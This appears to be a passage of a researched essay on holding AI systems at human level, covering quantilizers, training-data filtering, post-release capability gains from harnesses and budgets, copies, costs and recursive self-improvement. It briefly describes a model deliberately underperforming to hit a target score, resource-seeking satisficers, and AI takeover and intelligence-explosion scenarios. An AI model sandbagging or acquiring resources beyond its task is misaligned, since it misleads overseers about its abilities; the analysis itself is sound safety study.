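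Few other activities have all three. To build a Maia for accountants, a developer would need millions of accountants' decisions, the documents each accountant had at the time, and a reliable grade of each accountant's ability. Most human writing comes with no grade for its author, and a single grade wouldn't be enough because someone can be an excellent accountant and a poor writer.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that even in chess, the number of human games available limited Allie more than the size of its network did. Most online games are fast, so Allie's close match to human play applies to blitz. The researchers expect slower games, in which people think longer and play better, to be harder to imitate, so a program that matches someone with five minutes on the clock may not match the same person with two hours.

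### Aiming for less than the best result

Another approach is to change the system's goal. The simplest version is a satisficer, a system that accepts any result above a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. A satisficer told to earn $10,000 on the stock market would accept $10,000, whereas a maximiser would keep trying to earn more.

A threshold limits the system's goal, not its ability. It also doesn't rule out harmful methods, since a plan that earns $10 million by crashing the market meets the threshold too, and the rule gives the satisficer no reason to prefer a harmless plan. The system may not stop at the threshold if it aims to maximise its chance of reaching it. More money and computers could always raise that chance, say from 99.9 per cent to 99.99, so it would have much the same reason to acquire them as a maximiser would.

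Developers might try to train a model to a chosen level of ability by rewarding it most when its test score equals the human average. This risks producing a model that makes mistakes on purpose, as Turing's machine did in arithmetic, because a model that could answer every question correctly would earn the full reward by getting some wrong.

#### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful rule in *Quantilizers*, presented at a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, illustrates the problem with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from actions that are reasonably safe on average, such as those people would take. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal, keeps the best fraction q, and chooses at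 random from those, favouring the ones people take more often.

Suppose human traders are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and q is 0.1. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected profit, keeps the best 100 and picks one of them at random. Each of those 100 plans has a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, ten times its chance with a human trader.

Suppose the most profitable plan would crash the market and do $1 billion of damage, and the other 999 are harmless. A human trader would pick the harmful plan one time in 1,000, for an expected cost of $1 million. The quantilizer would pick it one time in 100, for an expected cost of $10 million. A maximiser would always pick it, at a cost of $1 billion.

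In general, a quantilizer is never more than 1/q times as likely as the people it starts from to take any particular action. For any cost c that can't be negative, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[c]$$

The idea's main attraction is that the bound holds even for harms nobody has foreseen. A developer who could recognise the plan that crashes the market could exclude it without needing the bound.

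The value of q also sets a level of performance. Suppose that the results of human plans follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. With q at 1, the system imitates people and averages 100. At 0.5 it averages about 112, at 0.1 about 126 and at 0.01 about 140. Of the methods considered so far, only this one lets designers say in advance how far a system may exceed people and how much harm that may do.

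#### Objections to quantilizers

The bound depends on how safe the human actions behind it are. If people cause a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 may cause one in every 1,000, and a system that makes a million decisions a day would make 1,000 in under two minutes. The actions also have to be safe when the system takes them. A person who sends an unwise email does limited damage, but thousands of copies of an AI system sending it at once could do far more.

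The guarantee weakens over long tasks. If the system picks from the best tenth at each of ten successive steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was among people. Performance also compounds, so a chess player who always chose from the best tenth of human moves would play far better than someone whose whole games were in the best tenth. The developer can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, but then the system has to commit to a plan before it knows what will happen.

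It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training one an open problem. A rough version seems simple to make, since the developer could have a model that imitates people write 100 plans, score them, and pick one of the best ten at random. The bound would then apply in full, but relative to the imitator, not to real people. If the imitator produced harmful plans that no person would have written, the quantilizer could pick one of them. The method therefore depends on accurate imitation, which is hard to achieve outside fields like chess.

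### Removing particular abilities

A developer could remove the abilities that would take a system beyond people, or those that would make it dangerous, instead of aiming at an overall level. For example, the developer could filter the training data. Maia 1100 is an extreme case, since its developers left out every game by stronger players. The developer of a language model would more likely remove text on a particular subject, such as how to make biological weapons.

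*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion adjustable settings, trained from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on as many as 300 million words and word fragments about the subject. But the models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search engine.

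Filtering therefore limits the model's ability, not just its outputs, because the model lacks the knowledge. It works best for abilities that depend on specific facts. Filtering out persuasion would be much harder, because people persuade one another in novels, emails and advertisements, and a model needs the same material to learn ordinary conversation. Even when a fact has been removed, a model may work it out by combining related facts left in other sources, as the model trained by Abreu and colleagues did.

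Filtering also gives little control over the exact level. A developer can remove half of the chemistry texts, but nobody can predict whether the resulting model will match a school pupil or a professional chemist.

Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy suggested a more direct method in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). They call an AI system artificially stupid at a task when its developers limit it to match human ability. They surveyed the limits of human thought and recommended which ones to build into a general system, including limits on its computing power and memory.

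Some of these limits are easy to specify. People can hold only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once, and a developer could restrict a system's working memory to match. But people get around this limit by writing things down. A system that couldn't do this would be worse off than an ordinary office worker, and if it were allowed to, it could do so much faster than a person. Slowing a system to human speed would prevent it from doing a year's work in a day, but it might still solve problems no person could solve in a lifetime.

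Artificial stupidity also tends to be easy to reverse. Capping a capable model's memory or speed leaves its trained abilities intact, so anyone who controls the computer can raise the cap. The method therefore works mainly when the operator wants to stay within the limit.

### What would carry over to a general system

Imitation would probably also work for other narrow tasks with plentiful records and graded results. For instance, a company with millions of scored customer-service conversations could train a system to perform about as well as its median employee. The system would have to reproduce the variety of people's answers, not just the most common one, or it would exceed the intended level, as Maia did.

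Imitating people of a chosen ability can give a general system more breadth than any person has. This problem does not arise with Maia, because everyone in its training data was playing chess. But a model that perfectly imitated 10,000 median workers, each in a different occupation, would be ordinary at every one of those jobs and yet able to do all 10,000, which no person can. Imitating less able people would lower the quality of its work without reducing its breadth.

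Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to match human ability without exceeding it. It rewards results whether or not a person could have achieved them, and developers use it because it produces abilities that imitation doesn't. A developer who wanted to stay at human level could avoid it, but their product would then be weaker than their competitors'. They could also use it and stop training when tests show a chosen level of ability, but a run that improves several abilities at once would again reach human level in some before others.

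Filtering the training data carries over best, because it doesn't require a scale of general ability. The developer has to recognise the subject they want to remove and test whether the model has failed to learn it. They could also test saved copies of the model during training and discard any that were too capable in an area that mattered. Together, these methods could keep a general system below human level in a few chosen fields, such as designing pathogens, while it far exceeded people in others. None of these methods offers a way to hold all of a system's abilities at human level at once.

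## Whether a system stays at its tested level once in use

After a developer trains a system to human level and tests it, users can still make it more capable without changing its weights, the internal numbers set by training. They can give it more computation, better tools or more attempts, or run many copies together. The developer therefore needs to know how far these methods can raise the system's ability above the tested level.

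### Gains without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews fourteen techniques for improving a finished model. Some only change how people use the model, while others need fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. The techniques cover tools, prompts, software that organises the model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data.

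To compare them, the researchers asked how much more training would have produced the same improvement. If a developer trained a model with computation $C$, and would have needed $C'$ to reach the improved score by training alone, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. For example, the model Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computation. Toolformer's gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning took about a thousandth as much computation as the original training.

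Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests and needed no fine-tuning, but it made each answer about ten times as expensive. These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues calculated them from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each technique also helps only on certain tests; a calculator, for example, doesn't help with history questions.

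Larger budgets still make a difference to recent models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the limit on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. They also let each model summarise earlier work when it ran out of room, and submit up to 999 answers.

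| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

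The two large gains are uncertain by 10 points or more either way, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The small gains on the programming tests are less surprising because testers already allow many tokens on those tests. Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets, so a test with a small budget may underestimate each generation by more than the last.

Repeated attempts also raised scores on all five tests, but a task counted as solved if any of the answers was right. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem and makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. A user who can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program's tests, will therefore get one 88 per cent of the time, while a user who has to pick at random will get one 10 per cent of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra attempts added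 25.2 points when the software reported to the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't.

### Astra's two scores

A recent example is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that ARC Prize scores by comparing the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize published results for it in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to select what to keep in its notes. The other harness, the provider's adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

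| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
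| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. In the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) suggests why. The company had noticed that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while its output fell to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest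 in the higher figure, but ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses and also found a large gap.

People outside the company that trained a model can make similar gains. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in ARC Prize's own test. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open-source harness that saved each game's history in a text file and let the same model search the file and write programs. Opus 5 wrote 734 programs across 25 games and completed every level. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent, which would put the same model below the average tester in ARC Prize's test and far above in the Strands harness. However, Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, and the comparison with people is uneven because ARC Prize's human testers could not run code.

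#### Which figure describes the model

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 on the same harness. TNW adds that an assembled system scored the 99.9 per cent, while OpenAI sells a model.

Neither figure describes the model alone, because a model can't play a game without software to pass on its moves. *When Agents Fail* (2026) writes an agent as $H[M]$, a model $M$ inside a harness $H$, and treats a score as meaningful only when the tester specifies both. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the highest score anyone can get from the model is more relevant to a limit at human level. Any developer can use the features in OpenAI's adapter, so 99.9 per cent is a better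 guide to what users can get from Astra.

Not all of this ability was necessarily in the weights already. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models to do without a harness what models of the same size had done with one. The trained models still performed worse, though the gap narrowed or closed when they were larger, they reasoned for longer, or the harness was simpler. A harness that carries out a search, for instance, may do work that a model of that size can't do in a short answer.

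Not every change of harness matters. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three harnesses on long AI research tasks. Each model's best score from three runs changed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the models' ranking stayed the same. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that later training has already taught strong models to work with ordinary coding software, so a specialised harness helps them less than it helps weaker models.

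These results are consistent if a harness matters most when it lacks something the model needs, such as a memory of the game so far. If so, testers could avoid many surprises by giving a system good tools, a working memory and a generous budget before its release. Someone might still find a better method afterwards.

### Many copies of one worker

Even if a system never did better work than a person, its users could get far more work from it than from one person, and testing a single copy's answers would not show this. If each copy matches one worker in quality and does as much in a year as that worker would do in ten, 10,000 copies can do at most 100,000 worker-years of work a year.

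Real output would be lower. If the copies spent 30 per cent of their time dividing up work and combining the results, the total would drop to 70,000 worker-years. Some work also can't be divided, because each step depends on the one before. If such work takes one worker ten years, it would take a copy one year, and the other 9,999 copies couldn't shorten that.

Waiting for experiments reduces the advantage further. Suppose a research project takes a person two years, half of it spent waiting for results. A copy would do the thinking in just over a month but still wait a year for results, so the project would take 1.1 years. The copies could work on other projects in the meantime, but they would need about as many experiments per year as 100,000 people, and laboratories might not keep up. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed* adds that after scientists verify a discovery, companies still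 have to learn how to mass-produce it.

Copies also share blind spots. Suppose a worker makes a mistake in 5 per cent of cases and an independent reviewer catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, leaving errors in 1 per cent. If the reviewer is another copy of the same system, and half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that every copy shares, errors remain in 3 per cent of cases. The shared mistakes would also recur in every copy's work, so a misread tax rule would harm the clients of all 10,000 copies rather than those of a single adviser.

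The example assumes a system that can do a worker's job, and current systems mostly can't. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the organisation tested six models in November 2026 on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did acceptable work on 15.8 per cent of a set of paid freelance projects. That was the highest result so far, up from 2.5 per cent for the best AI when the test came out.

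There are already enough computers to run 10,000 copies of today's models. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI could already run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If that pace continued, an operator with a constant share of the total could go from 10,000 copies to a million in about three years. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* warns against assuming that all this capacity would go to AI researchers, because most of it serves paying customers.

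#### Whether the group exceeds human level

Some would say that 10,000 fast copies are already beyond human level, and Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence gives this view some support. The definition compares what a system can do in at most one year with what tens of thousands of experts can do in ten. At the low end, 10,000 experts would do 100,000 expert-years of work. If each copy matched an expert in ability but worked ten times as fast, and the group lost no efficiency, 10,000 copies would do the same amount of work in one year.

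But an equal amount of work doesn't guarantee an equal result. A hundred thousand people who can each jump 1.8 metres still can't clear a bar at 2.4 metres. The advantage of many AI copies over people would be clearest in work that divides easily, such as checking old software for faults. A developer that promises to stop at human level therefore needs to specify how many copies may run and how fast, or the promise covers only the quality of the work.

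### What human-level work would cost

Toby Ord argues against this picture in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit. Developers can improve a model by training it more, which they pay for mainly once, or by having it do more computation on each task, which adds an expense every time. He estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training with extra computation per task makes each use about ten times as expensive.

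Ord imagines that AI needs two more jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 before it transforms society. That jump took roughly 100 times as much computation, so two more would take 10,000 times as much. If developers got the improvement from inference compute alone, work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. In the example above, 100,000 worker-years at 2,000 hours each would cost $2 trillion instead of $200 million.

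On this view, a system could reach human level in tests years before it had much effect on the economy. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the first superhuman systems might also be too expensive to run in large numbers, which would make an AI takeover harder and give researchers time to study them. Ord agreed but said prices would eventually fall.

#### How fast the price could fall

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and almost 32-fold for the more capable models. Epoch AI puts the fall at 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token at constant quality falls much more slowly, by about 40 per cent a year. If the price falls by a factor of $f$ each year, it takes $\ln 10{,}000/\ln f$ years to fall 10,000-fold.

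| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time for a 10,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, lower figure | 5-fold | 5.7 years |
| *The Price of Progress*, upper figure | 10-fold | 4 years |
| Epoch AI | 13-fold | 3.6 years |
| Zhu, per token | 1.67-fold | 18 years |

AI would start to compete with people well before the price reached $1. A 200-fold fall would be enough to compete with a worker who costs $50 an hour, and would take 3.3 years at the fivefold rate or 2.3 years at the tenfold rate.

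Zhu's estimate is lower partly because it covers the whole range of models on sale from January 2025 to July 2026, while the higher estimates mostly track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. Zhu's index didn't fall in the last seven months of that period. Zhu warns against forecasting from such a short and uneven period, so the 18-year figure only illustrates how much the result depends on the measure.

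Employers care more about the price of a finished task, which can rise while tokens get cheaper. If a new model charges half as much per token but uses three times as many, the task costs 50 per cent more. Zhu tried to measure this price in three ways. Two results showed a rise and one a fall, but all three were too uncertain to establish the direction of the change. The main problem was that the token counts for each model came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months as well. Zhu has withdrawn the finished-task result from the paper's first version because the data couldn't support it. The revised paper therefore provides no evidence that finished work is getting more expensive, and it does not test Epoch AI's much faster estimate.

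Other evidence suggests that AI labour may never have been as expensive as Ord feared. According to the AI safety group Redwood Research, leading models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, for roughly 3 per cent of what a person would cost. That share has not grown as the models have become more capable. If the figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost as much as successful ones, the true share is nearer 6 per cent, which is still cheap.

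Astra's results also complicate the argument, because the adapter both raised the score and lowered the cost. Even so, ARC Prize's runs cost far more per game than it paid its human testers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts Ord's point that harder tasks need longer outputs, which someone has to pay for each time. But it argues that the cost of any fixed level of ability falls quickly. The expensive period after a system first reaches human level is therefore likely to last a few years at most, unless prices fall as slowly as Zhu's index does.

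### Limits on speed, copies and spending

Limits on use could restrain a system in some ways that training can't. A rule that allowed one copy, running at human speed, would reduce the output in the example from 100,000 worker-years a year to one, but it wouldn't change the quality of the work. A limit on tokens per task would lower the quality in some fields. Results from McFadyen and colleagues suggest that it would make a model worse at hard mathematics but make little difference to its medical answers. A fixed token limit would also become less restrictive over time, because newer models tend to do more with the same number of tokens.

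A limit in dollars would loosen even faster if prices kept falling. If they fell tenfold each year, $50 would buy after three years what had cost $50,000. But Zhu found that the price of a given model fell by only about 7 per cent a year, and that nearly all of the improvement came from new models. A spending limit on one unchanging model, sold only by its developer, might therefore loosen only slightly.

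The developer is in the best position to enforce such limits while the model runs on computers it controls. It can count a customer's tokens, slow down the answers and cap the number of copies that run at once. Customers could partly get around these limits by opening several accounts.

Controlling the harness is much harder, because much of it can run on the customer's own computer. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gave models a searchable log of everything that had happened in an ARC-AGI-3 game. With little more than this log and ordinary coding tools, the models scored within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier harnesses, using between a quarter and a sixth as many tokens. If a developer turned off its own memory features, it would inconvenience customers who run their own harness but wouldn't stop them from adding memory themselves.

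Developers could also allow for gains after release by stopping early. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, in which developers apply protections when a model tests somewhat below the dangerous level. It is hard to choose the buffer's size. For Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, the official score and the one Strands Agents reported differ by about 70 points, and a buffer that large would not fit below an average human score of 48. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety rules only 25 per cent for how they accounted for such gains. The rules mentioned the uncertainty but did not specify how much room to leave for it.

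A developer that limited its customers would also lose some of them to competitors that didn't, so lasting limits would probably have to come from governments. Regulators could require the companies that run models to record how many copies each customer uses, much as banks record large payments. That would work best for a handful of large providers.

None of these controls works the same way once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model at any speed, add tools and memory, and fine-tune it for a small fraction of the original training cost. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best public models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading systems. If that lag holds, a limit that applied only to the leading developers' own services would restrict access to a given level of ability for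 about a year.

Once a model's weights are public, regulators can control its use only through the hardware. One graphics card can run only a few copies, so someone who wanted to run 10,000 would have to rent or build a data centre, which a government could find and inspect. Regulators might therefore be able to limit large groups of copies, but they would have almost no way to stop one person from giving a single copy better tools and letting it try a problem a hundred times.

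## Whether human-level AI would speed up its own improvement

AI built to match human intelligence might not stay at that level, even if nobody planned to go further. Human-level systems could do AI research and find better ways to build AI, and their successors would be better still at research. This feedback loop could quickly carry AI past human level. It could also fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the systems' ability to find them.

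### From Good's argument to human-level systems

The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Chalmers's third premise, that AI++ will follow AI+, relies on similar reasoning.

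Good started from a machine that was already far more intelligent than any human, so his argument doesn't show that human-level AI would be unstable. But human researchers improve AI every year, and systems that only matched them could do the same in much larger numbers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million artificial researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading companies employ thousands of people. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a system uses perhaps 500,000 to do a researcher's daily work. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

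The relevant human level is that of a professional AI researcher. The median adult can't design a better language model, so a system that matched the median adult at everything would not speed up its own improvement. A system with uneven abilities might do so if it were good enough at AI research, even while below the median adult at many other tasks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise concludes that the point where improvements begin to amplify one another need not fall at any particular level of ability.

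The loop also does not force developers past human level. If AI researchers halve the computation needed to train a system, the developer can build the same system for half the price or spend the same amount on a more capable one. A developer that wanted to stay at human level could choose the cheaper system every time, but its competitors probably would not.

### A simple model of the loop

Let A be the ability of AI systems and R the total research done so far. In the simplest model, ability grows as a power of that total, and the systems do research at a rate proportional to their ability:

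$$A=R^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=cA$$

The constant c sets the overall speed, and r measures how much ability a given increase in research adds. Each doubling of ability takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. By then the systems are doing research twice as fast, so the time required changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{(1-r)/r}$$

If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

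| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | More than 50 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Even with r at 0.7, ability would double three times in a little over four years, which could take a system that began at human level well beyond it. Progress would stop for good only if there were a ceiling, which this model leaves out.

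Whether growth in A makes AI more intelligent depends on what A measures. Ord points out that many models of the loop use the efficiency of AI systems and do not directly represent their intelligence. If A is the number of researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run, an explosion in A means an enormous population of researchers who may each remain at human level. If A is the efficiency of training, developers can use the gains to build more capable systems, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable system is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

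### How large r might be

Chan and colleagues, including Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, two of the main developers of such models, rely on Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates. Ho and Whitfill compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the data for two of the three areas are compatible with a loop that fades.

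Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages that full automation of AI research would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They start with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, and assume that r stays constant and nothing else holds research back.

Their calculation uses a more general model, in which r is the ratio of two numbers:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},\qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

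E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the simple model above, λ is 1. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is really 1 and r is about right, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If instead β is about right, r falls to 0.99 and progress doesn't accelerate.

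A different method gives a value of r near 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of all the inputs to research, including computation and people. They take both growth rates to be about threefold a year. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they list vary widely. A rate of 2.5-fold a year would make r about 0.8, and a tenfold rate would make it 2.1.

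All these figures come from years when computing power grew very fast, and some algorithmic improvements help only in very large models. Some gains attributed to researchers may therefore have depended on having more computers, which would make the estimates of r too high for a loop running on a fixed number of computers. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, which would make the estimates too low. The evidence doesn't establish whether r is above 1, and I would not rely much on any forecast that depends on r being 1.2 instead of 0.9.

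### Whether harder research would stop the loop

The best-known objection is that ideas get harder to find, as the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law suggests. Genewein and colleagues answer that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. A company could run about 20 times as many within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute grows as fast as they estimate, the company could run 18 times as many at the same cost after a little over a year.

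That reply rests on the wrong comparison, because the difficulty of research depends on how much progress has already been made, not on how many years have passed. If AI did fifty years of chip research in five, it would also face fifty years' worth of added difficulty in that time.

Even so, the chip figures are less of a problem for the loop than they look. If chips doubled in power every two years for 44 years, they doubled 22 times, so an 18-fold increase in researchers means only about 14 per cent more researchers for each doubling. A loop in which every doubling of efficiency doubled the number of researchers would easily keep up. However, chips also needed ever more expensive factories, and software may run out of good ideas sooner.

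Accelerating growth can't continue forever. Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad (2024), call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. These points don't establish whether those limits are near human level, and the laws of physics don't rule out a loop that multiplies AI's efficiency a thousandfold before fading.

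### Experiments, weak links and waiting

Artificial researchers would still need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs, and that most of the rest went into experiments. If a company with a fixed number of computers runs a thousand times as many researchers, each has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before. If every tenfold increase in researchers, with the same computers, doubled the rate of progress, a thousandfold increase would make progress only eight times as fast. If researchers can do nothing useful without more experiments, adding researchers would not speed up progress at all.

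In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far researchers can substitute for computation from how companies' choices changed with prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. As Chan and colleagues report them, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. The loop could escape the limit if researchers learned to predict from small experiments what will work in large models. They can already do this to some extent, but small experiments may reveal little about the largest systems.

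AI will also be better at some parts of research than others. If two processes each use half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that process's computation would make training only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the parts AI can't improve. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing new kinds of model.

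The same unevenness could produce a runaway that is hard to describe in terms of human level. The loop requires only that AI be good at AI research. It could drive that ability, along with programming and mathematics, far beyond any person's, while progress in work that can't be scored quickly and reliably continued at its usual pace. Ord suggests, as an extreme case, that even unlimited effective compute might not make a system better than people at everything if it had no way to learn which answers were good.

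In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that this kind of growth requires the time for each loop of improvement to shrink towards zero. His main objection is that he thinks some minimum time is much more likely. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If three months were the minimum, Solomonoff's computers would eventually double in speed four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase. That limit would rule out infinite growth, but it would hardly keep AI at human level.

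In an interview in July, Ord also doubted that AI would take over the most important parts of research. Writing code may not be what holds researchers back. They also have to notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new architectures, and he said current AI systems had not shown that they could do this. He thought an intelligence explosion was credible but unlikely. His doubt about AI's research abilities is a stronger reason to expect AI to stall near human level than the time each loop takes, because it concerns abilities that the best researchers have and AI may lack.

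### What AI research by AI achieved in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure the loop, and concluded in September that it was "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration by itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about seven points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those seven points also make research three times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at about a 15 per cent gain in research productivity per point, although exact compounding gives a figure closer to 17.

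Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent for each of the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of around tenfold. The researchers think the self-reported fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold.

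But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity rose only 1.5-fold over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six, the recent rate would be about 18 per cent a point, just above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the data to rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues say that the loop appears to be getting stronger and could soon become self-sustaining.

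The companies' own figures show rapid automation. According to Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, and the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", under only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, which may differ from how much it helps.

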